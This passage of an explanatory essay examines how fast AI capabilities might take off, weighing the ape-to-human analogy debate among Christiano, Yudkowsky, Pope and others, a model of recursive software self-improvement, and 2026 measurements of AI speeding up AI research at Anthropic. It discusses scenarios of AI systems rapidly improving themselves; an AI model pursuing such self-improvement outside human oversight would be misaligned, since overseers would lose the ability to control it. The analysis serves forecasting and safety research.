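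He also pointed out that knowledge helps whole groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals. Someone who teaches the next generation a useful skill will have very few extra surviving children as a result, even if the group eventually takes over a continent.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness the whole time. If the ability to learn from others makes an AI much more useful, Christiano expects developers to build in a weak version as soon as they can, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive. An AI at a "chimpanzee" stage would then already be worth a fair fraction of a human-level one, and usefulness would rise smoothly.

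Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this argument with an imagined case. Suppose someone trains for years as a physicist and then needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. Their training helps them learn the algebra much faster than a beginner would. A graph of their abilities would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. The jump would appear because they hadn't been trying to learn algebra before, so it would be odd to conclude that people learn algebra in jumps, or that the physicist had made a mistake by not learning it earlier. Shah made the same point about culture, which he said evolution "wasn't trying" to produce.

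Saying that evolution "tries" to do something is imprecise. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. That essay is about what AIs will want, which is also the main topic Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to discuss in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The objection barely weakens an argument about speed, because Shah's version works as well without mentioning goals. Natural selection did not favour early forms of culture, but developers will favour their equivalents in AI.

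Experiments with children give this some support. In a 2007 comparison, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but far better on tasks that involved learning from other people. We would expect roughly this result if the important change was in a narrow set of social abilities. But children of that age have most of their mental development ahead of them, and adults are much better than chimpanzees at nearly everything. Nobody can easily tell how much of the adult advantage comes from better brains and how much from years of instruction.

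People also differ enormously in ability. John von Neumann was vastly better at mathematics than most people, though his brain was about the same size as theirs. Christiano accepted that his argument is weaker in explaining these differences, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than it ever did in chimpanzees.

### Why other animals have so little culture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reduced Christiano's argument to two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs? He put the probability of a yes at about 50% for the first question and about 30% for the second.

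Christiano's argument seems to need both. If the answers were independent, the argument would have a 15% chance of holding. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He thought the two questions were closely linked, his numbers were very rough, and the dispute covered a small part of what determines takeoff speed.

Humans did evolve, so the answer to the first question depends on what counts as a simple change. In his discussion with Shah, Ngo said he meant one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. He also offered a version in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano should expect the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was. Shah did expect that, at least if the breeders could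 reward early signs of intelligence and culture, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

Much of what the jump from apes to humans shows depends on why culture stayed so limited in other species. Ngo considered three possible reasons and guessed how likely each was to be the most important.

He gave 45% to the idea that selection didn't favour cultural skills directly. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and even with one, the listener may be lied to and the speaker may get nothing in return. Shah doubted that a monkey with a mutation giving it a little bit of culture would have more children. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to evolve other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives, and the biologist Kevin Laland thinks language began that way too. Ngo found it hard to see why altruism could get started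 in chimpanzees but culture, which is supposedly even more useful, could not.

He gave 40% to the idea that cultural skills are not worth much until a species is already good at other things. His evidence was work by Hannah Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and passes it on to one other learner. The chain then breaks, on average, at link number

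1 / (1 − p)

If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p = 90%, the chain of copying breaks, on average, at the tenth link. With p = 95%, it breaks at the twentieth, so a small improvement in copying doubles the expected life of a skill. With p = 99%, it breaks at the hundredth. Culture could therefore rapidly become more valuable to a species whose memory and attention improve only gradually.

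The formula alone gives a steep curve but no threshold, since halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain whatever the starting rate. A threshold appears once a skill can spread to several learners. Suppose 100 people have a skill and each passes it on to an average of R others before dying. After 50 generations, about eight people have the skill if R is 0.95, and about 1,150 have it if R is 1.05. A small difference in how well people teach or copy a skill can therefore determine whether it dies out or spreads widely.

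Someone objected to Ngo that skills vary in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so a species might cross the threshold for one skill long before the other, and its total stock of skills could grow quite smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point but thought copying errors matter more when skills build on one another. That seems right, because a species that keeps forgetting how to make rope will not get as far as building boats, even if some of its members are clever enough to design them.

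Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complicated for a brain without much general ability. Infants learn language very easily, but perhaps only because of a great deal of earlier evolution. Both this explanation and the previous one count against Christiano's view, because they imply that even a breeder who wanted culture from the start would have had to wait for other abilities to develop, and would then have seen culture improve fast. AI developers might likewise have to wait for other abilities to develop before some important skill improves fast.

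### Could developers miss something as large?

Even if Christiano is right that evolution passed over something simple and powerful for millions of years, his conclusion about AI follows only if developers won't do the same. Ngo thought they quite possibly would. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks, for example, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could transform an ape's prospects.

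Historical evidence from other technologies supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It finds that large discontinuities are extremely rare, and it finds no convincing argument for expecting them more often in AI. When someone finally finds a good idea that a field has overlooked for decades, the first version usually works badly and important measures of progress barely move.

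Ngo replied that AI differs from most technologies because an automatic process, gradient descent, does most of the detailed design, so computing power matters as much as ideas. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, more of one makes up for a lack of the other, and steadily cheaper computing smooths out the effect of occasional insights. If they are complements, an insight is worth more when there is more computing power to use it on. An idea that researchers overlook for ten years would then have a much bigger effect when they find it. Ngo guessed that the two were closer to substitutes when researchers programmed a lot of specialised knowledge into AI, and had since become more like complements.

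He also doubted that developers can select for exactly what they want. They may train AIs on what is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other work, as happened with GPT-3, a language model that learned by predicting text. An ability that nobody is measuring can then appear suddenly, for the same reason that culture did in apes. Christiano had already granted that this happens within a single training run, but his claim was about the whole field, where hundreds of teams try different methods and keep the ones that prove useful.

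Shah found Ngo's comparison strange because people, even if they are poor at long-term planning, are far better at it than natural selection. He added that Christiano's argument doesn't require them to be good at it, since developers as dumb as evolution would still make continuous progress in usefulness as long as they kept selecting for it.

That last point goes a little too far, because steady selection for a target doesn't guarantee steady progress if the target is all or nothing. In Avida, the researchers rewarded EQU from the start, yet in one population a single mutation took the organisms from failing at it to performing it perfectly. Usefulness is mostly not all or nothing, because people can fill in for whatever an AI can't yet do, as Ngo noted, whereas a wild animal gets no such help.

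### Yudkowsky's reply

Going through Christiano's essay in a live discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that evolution wasn't selecting either species for general usefulness, and that AI's path should look at least somewhat different if developers do select for it. He still thought the jump from apes to humans was very informative about what kinds of minds are possible.

Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. The same brains can also build a nuclear power station, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor practised. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes after the split from chimpanzees, so some fairly small addition to an ape's brain must improve performance in a huge range of fields at once. In Yudkowsky's words, "you move a bump and get a lump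 of capability out the other side." This conclusion holds whatever evolution was selecting for.

He also argued that a system can have nearly all the parts of another but little of its effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact on the world. No company with 95% of Amazon's ideas has a tenth of its stock-market value, and no digital currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

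The argument about the small addition is good, but it depends on how much the addition achieves by itself. A human with no access to anyone else's knowledge could not build a nuclear power station either, or even a decent boat. If the addition mainly lets people learn from each other, then the breadth of human ability comes from thousands of years of accumulated discoveries in many fields, and the change in the brain was necessary for nuclear power but supplied little of what it requires. However, some individuals make outsized discoveries, which suggests that humans are also unusually good at reasoning. It would be a strange coincidence if general reasoning and cultural learning had appeared at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so perhaps each made the other more valuable.

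Christiano had tried to put a limit on how much the ape case could count for. Suppose there is some probability q that evolution would produce a jump like this even if intelligence improves smoothly by nature, just because selection changed its target. Then

change in the odds in favour of naturally abrupt intelligence ≤ 1/q

Suppose the jump from apes to humans had at least probability q of happening even if intelligence is not naturally abrupt. Seeing the jump should then multiply the odds that intelligence is naturally abrupt by at most 1/q, since the jump can't be more than certain if intelligence is abrupt. The odds would at most double if q is one half, but could rise twentyfold if q is one in twenty.

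Yudkowsky didn't dispute the reasoning, but he thought q was low. He replied that people who invent a specific story to explain away an inconvenient fact tend to overrate how likely that story was beforehand. He also called Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because showing that evolution differs from AI development doesn't show that AI development will be smooth. He accused Christiano of treating smoothness as a default that needed no defence. This criticism is partly fair. Christiano does defend smoothness, by citing the record of other technologies, but his explanation of the ape case only removes a piece of evidence for abruptness and adds none for smoothness.

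### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's abilities across many fields at once. Pope starts from the fact that two processes, one inside the other, produced human intelligence. Evolution is the outer optimiser, the process that shapes a learner, and the brain is that learner, the inner optimiser.

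In most animals, nearly everything the brain learns disappears at death. The next generation inherits genes, which selection has altered very slightly, and has to learn everything else again. Humans pass on part of what they have learned. Pope argues that this alone explains the jump, because brains learn so much faster than genes change:

1. Suppose a brain makes two small updates to what it has learned every second.
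2. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates. Evolution makes one update to the genes in the same time.
3. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture and survives.
4. Culture still gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genes.

On this account, brains improved smoothly for a long time, with no sudden change needed, but the improvements made little difference while each generation's learning was lost. Once people could pass some of that learning on, progress sped up enormously.

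The figure of 100,000 is very uncertain. It counts one update to a brain as equal to one generation of selection, although a generation of selection changes many genes at once. If selection added 600 bits per generation, as in the example based on Hledík and colleagues' limit, and each brain update were worth one bit, culture would be only about 200 times as fast. The one part in 10,000 is also a guess, and millions of people spend their lives learning the same things. But culture would still be much faster under most reasonable assumptions, and the historical record supports this. People went from the first farms to computers in about 500 generations, fewer than a single new gene variant with a 3% advantage typically takes to spread.

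Pope then argues that AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. To be as wasteful as evolution, a company would have to run millions of small training runs, delete what each model had learned, and use the results only to adjust the starting design slightly. Companies instead put most of their computing power into one large run. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, but without much benefit. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later work got nearly the same results after removing almost all of the inner process.

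Companies usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing all the computation from earlier models would hardly change the rate of progress, because each leading model takes far more computation to train than the last. If every model took ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have taken only about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AIs could cause one by doing AI research, with progress speeding up around the point where they contribute more than people do. They could also cause one by seeking out their own new training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, since neither would suddenly unlock a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

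### Why the waste lasted so long

Many animals besides humans pass on information without genes. Young chimpanzees watch their mothers crack nuts, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. Monkeys have brain cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey perform it, and these cells seem well suited to imitation. Animals could therefore pass on knowledge long before humans existed. If doing so was so valuable, it is strange that they made so little use of it, and something else may have made it more worthwhile for humans.

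Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. This would explain how the large benefit of sharing ideas could remain out of reach for a long time. AI developers don't have this problem, because language models could learn from an enormous written culture from the start, and developers have always rewarded them for using it well.

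Culture may have been a new kind of evolutionary search as well as a better channel for passing on knowledge. Ideas vary as they spread from person to person, and the more successful ones spread further. This search runs much faster than genetic evolution, and it led to the use of fire, trade and writing. On this view, the decisive event was the start of the new search, which might have depended on one particular invention in communication, though nobody knows whether it did. Pope concludes that we can learn nothing from evolution about how fast AI will advance, but this follows only if his explanation of the human case is correct and complete, and the evidence isn't good enough to show that.

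Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticised the conclusion on more general grounds in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that if human civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the fast history must be evidence against gradual progress. The argument is correct, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. Pope's explanation raises q, the probability in the formula above that a jump would happen for reasons peculiar to evolution. The higher q is, the less we can infer from the jump about intelligence in general.

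Mowshowitz also questioned whether the inner learner would need a billionfold advantage, arguing that an AI only a hundred times as fast as whatever came before it would still transform the world. He thought Pope's two routes to fast takeoff closely resembled human culture. AIs that do AI research are like people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that gather their own training data are like people writing textbooks for their children. If an AI matched human researchers and ran at machine speed in many copies, he saw no reason why research shouldn't become orders of magnitude faster. AIs might take over research one task at a time, but he expected the whole process to take a few years at most, compared with centuries for industrial civilisation.

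### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes rejects the comparison with evolution for a reason that has nothing to do with culture. He thinks it puts gradient descent in the wrong role. People who compare gradient descent with evolution imagine it designing an intelligent learner from nothing, while the programmers look at the result and have no idea how it works. Byrnes prefers this comparison:

| In humans | In AI |
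|---|---|
| The genome | The code that programmers write |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained system |

Evolution wrote the genome, so its counterpart in AI is the programmers, who have foresight.

He argues that automatic search is good at designing things that are very complicated but quick to run. For example, a program that recognises trucks in photographs has to reflect many details about trucks, but a computer can test it thousands of times a second. Learning methods have fairly simple principles, but testing one properly can take a large computer weeks. So people have invented all the important ones themselves, and used automatic search at most to adjust some settings. The evolutionary searches described earlier mostly fit this pattern, although systems such as AlphaEvolve have since begun to rewrite whole algorithms.

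If Byrnes is right, the pace of evolution is a poor guide to how fast people will find better learning methods, but takeoff could still be fast. GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 because nobody had yet invented the type of network it uses, and Byrnes explains the absence of human-level AI in 2021 the same way. Another invention of that kind could come at any time, and his argument doesn't limit how much difference it would make.

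### AIs that keep what they learn

Byrnes also points out that GPT-3 stopped learning when its training ended, while people keep learning as they think. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard problem learns things in the first five that they use in the next five, and they still remember them the following week. A person whose brain stopped updating would be like someone with amnesia. Mowshowitz reports a related comment by Byrnes, that language models could not learn on their own the way people do, or the way AlphaZero did when it mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

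Pope's case may have a gap. If an AI works out something new in one conversation and its parameters stay the same, the discovery is lost unless someone saves it, so thousands of copies may each solve the same problem separately. Animal life before culture was much like this, which suggests that AIs able to keep and share their discoveries could improve suddenly.

How suddenly AI would improve by learning from its work depends on how much of that experience is now wasted. In an invented example, a company trains a model on 20 trillion words, and its copies then process 100 trillion words a month at work. In a year they process 60 times as much text as the model was trained on. If the company had been discarding all of this text and then found a way to learn from it, its usable experience would increase greatly, but by far less than the factor of a billion in Pope's account of evolution. The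 real benefit would be smaller than this increase suggests, since most everyday work repeats what is already known and developers can train later models on some of the records. It might be larger if a few of the records contained discoveries that were useful everywhere.

Some systems already accumulate knowledge in a limited way, such as AlphaEvolve with its stored programs and the Darwin Gödel Machine with its inherited tools. Neither changed its underlying language model, and both improved in steps that researchers could follow.

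Software could pass on knowledge far more accurately than people do, because a perfect copy of an AI has every skill of the original, while a human apprentice needs years and still gets things wrong. Combining what a thousand copies have learned is harder, because their changes may conflict. The AI also has to tell its good ideas from its bad ones, or it will pass on mistakes just as accurately. Pope suggested that this kind of learning works where it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one. Mowshowitz thought it was enough that the AI could judge answers at all. AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who had won, and mathematical proofs can be checked, but many other fields have no such test.

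In the comments on Pope's essay, a reader suggested that the inner learner might instead be the long chain of reasoning that newer language models write before they answer. Developers train the models on the results of this reasoning, so a long chain looks a little like a lifetime of learning inside a larger process. The reply was that training can use the content of the reasoning to update the model, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes, and that the model doesn't start from nothing each time. So this arrangement already avoids most of the waste that Pope blames for the human jump.

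### What each explanation predicts

If Christiano is right, the abilities that developers measure and sell should improve fairly steadily, and surprises should come mostly in abilities that nobody was aiming for. In the 2021 discussion, he expected coding assistants to start out almost useless and improve gradually until they sped up programming a great deal. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, an early assistant, was already surprisingly capable when it appeared. Coding assistants have since taken several years to reach a professional standard, much as Christiano described. Generality also arrived early and in a weak form, as he had predicted. GPT-3 could attempt an enormous range of tasks but did most of them badly, whereas apes did a few things well until their descendants could do nearly everything.

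Yudkowsky's explanation predicts that some modest change in design will improve an AI in many fields at once, including fields it was never trained for. He conceded in 2021 that the first general AI might well be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he pointed out that it would have advantages no early human had, such as exact arithmetic and access to its own code, and that its developers could give it a hundred times as much computing power soon afterwards. Smooth progress so far doesn't refute his prediction, because he can say that nobody has made the crucial change yet. This also makes the prediction hard to test in advance.

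Pope's explanation suggests looking for places where AIs lose most of what they learn, since fixing a larger loss would produce a larger jump. Lewis and Laland's result suggests watching error rates instead. Their formula for copying also applies to an AI that works through a long task and fails at its first uncorrected mistake. At 90% reliability per step, it gets through about ten steps, and at 99%, about a hundred. The length of the tasks it can finish would therefore rise much faster than its reliability, with no change in the kind of mind it has.

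Under any of these explanations, progress could be smooth and still fast. Suppose an AI with the overall ability of a chimpanzee needed to be three times as large to match a human. By the usual rule for training language models, it would also need about three times as much data, so training would take roughly nine times as much computation. Evolution took six million years to make a change of that size, but a company can buy nine times as much computation within a few years.

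Christiano expects AI to overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is driving progress about as fast as they are, just as culture overtook genetic evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in human history that was supposed to have happened. One reasonable answer is the period of over a million years when early humans made much the same kind of handaxe, and culture seems to have changed about as slowly as bodies did. Christiano thinks AI might first take about a year to double the speed of AI research, then six months to double it again, then three. Yudkowsky expects something closer to weeks or hours. As Ngo remarked, both are far faster than most people outside this debate have in mind.

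## What measurements of AI research show about the speed of self-improvement

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so we have direct evidence on whether an AI that designs AI raises its own rate of improvement, as premise (4) claims. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each improved only one part of an AI system. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published figures on how fast whole companies are improving their models. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how strong the feedback loop must be to sustain itself.

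### The returns parameter

Suppose a company hands all its AI research over to AI and never buys another chip. Its AI systems can still look for better software, which here means training methods, network designs, data and anything else that isn't hardware. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, and that research finds still better software. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two forces in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the outcome depends on a number called r:

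r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Cumulative research effort is all the work that has ever gone into AI software. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient. (This r plays the part of the exponent a in the earlier growth equations, which used the letter r for something else.)

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the total effort by 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. Meanwhile the AI researchers have become twice as productive. So

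time for a doubling = time for the previous one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 20 months |

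Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but the difference takes a while to show when r is close to 1. The second doubling takes 5.3 months if r is 1.2 and 7.1 months if r is 0.8, and a year or two of noisy data might not be enough to tell these apart. r also won't stay the same forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and concluded that r is probably above 1. The estimate is very uncertain, and in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes about 60% as long.

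*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. Cumulative research effort would have had to grow more than 700-fold over those seven years for r to be below 1, and the number of researchers probably grew much less than that. So r might be high, but it is hard to measure because the researchers also had far more computing power for their experiments each year. If the extra computing power produced much of the improvement, r would be lower for a company that stopped buying chips.

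The parameter covers only the feedback loop in which AI improves software. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers two others, in which AI designs better chips and helps to manufacture more of them. Both involve factories, so they should take longer to start than the software loop.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement can keep accelerating. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas generally become harder to find, and cites falling research productivity in other fields. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

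This is good evidence that research gets harder, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Research effort increased 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. If chips could have designed their successors without any other input, they would have improved faster and faster, even though each improvement was harder to find than the last. Thorstad's case is stronger for the economy as a whole, where the same study implies an r of only about a third. AI software has so far looked more like chips than like the whole economy, though nobody knows how long that will last.

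Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. To tell whether progress is slowing in the sense that matters for self-improvement, we would need to measure how much more AI research a better system can do.

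Cunningham and colleagues come closest to doing this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep progress speeding up, without more human researchers or computing power. They measure progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. So they conclude that the feedback loop doesn't yet sustain itself but has been getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers may well misjudge how much faster AI makes them.

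### Does scarce computing power cap the gain?

Much AI research consists of running experiments, which use a lot of computing power. A thousand AI researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting. The benefit of adding researchers therefore depends on how much thinking can replace experiments.

Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold and computing power stays the same. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, and the chips were already fully occupied, the extra researchers add nothing. If labour and computing power matter equally and can partly replace each other, research output rises by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) under the standard formula in economics. If labour can easily replace computing power, output rises by more.

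Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) made the best-known attempt to find out whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, the two were good substitutes. In another, which took into account that experiments near the frontier need ever larger models, they were such strong complements that a shortage of computing power would probably prevent an intelligence explosion.

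Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power and long training runs would slow AI progress, but think it could still accelerate. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments and finish each training run sooner. This helps only if researchers can still learn about large models from small experiments. If they always have to test ideas at the largest scale, and that scale keeps growing, better algorithms don't free up much computing power.

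Code output alone doesn't show how much faster AI research has become. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that its engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the speedup in research from an earlier figure of this kind. One reader commented that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs the same amount of that other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. A 45-fold increase therefore means that this other work isn't a strict bottleneck for code, but the additional code may be worth much less. Another reader reported that their team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

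### Choosing experiments well

When computing power is scarce, a researcher can compensate by choosing better experiments. Foresight helps a search in this way, and researchers can now measure it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they write the code to run them.

Jaffe and Sherburn made eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each, the model under test described an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one throughout, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then chose its next experiment, continuing until it had used 40 hours on a single H100, a chip common in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and gave them the same assistant and limits. At least two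 experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main result is a multiplier, which is the best expert's computing time divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that.

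A different measure from the same runs, which ignores how quickly the models reached their final scores, shows no such speed-up. Those scores doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be correct, because late improvements take a lot of computing time. If an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the last 10%, a model that finishes at 90% has a multiplier of a quarter and one that finishes level with the expert has a multiplier of 1, so raising the final score by about a tenth quadruples the multiplier. Some of the recent surge may therefore have come from models reaching the level at which small gains in score save a lot of computing time. Those savings are real, but the three-month doubling doesn't measure how fast models are becoming better scientists in general.

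Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight directly by describing 1,173 experiments from their runs to various models and asking the models to predict the scores. Newer models predict better, and the best have closed about half the gap between simply repeating the previous score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around 2030. Better prediction saves computing time because researchers can skip experiments whose results are already clear.

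The models still had some weaknesses as scientists. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

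None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The models mostly combined or adjusted known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the reason may be the limit of 40 hours on one chip more than a limit of AI. Either way, the test measures skill at refining known ideas, and the trend could slow if further progress needs new ones.

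TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving, and AI does worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for chance and about 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers later wrote in four fields. The AI agents fell well short of the human communities. They were fairly good at finding the general directions a field was taking, but much worse at turning these into the specific approaches people later pursued. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so an AI would score lower for an unusual idea even if it was better.

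### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether all this produces faster progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company, between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Reasonable changes to the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned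 to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

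Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate of 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could say that it had found something important, but not what it was, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

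If the estimate is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computation. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
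2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace for a year takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times.

This is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain, and that having ten times as many employees would be much less useful than having each one think and work ten times as fast.

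The calculation can support either side of the dispute about takeoff. Research labour has already increased tenfold, and AI seems to have supplied most of the increase. But the pace of progress only doubled, so scarce experiments and harder ideas offset most of the gain. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is a reason for caution, because an acceleration can be mostly due to AI and still depend on the company continuing to buy more chips. It would then weaken if the supply of chips stopped growing.

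Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

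### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR also tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by timing skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That growth over 20 months is an average doubling time of about 4.2 months, so the latest rate is only slightly faster, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

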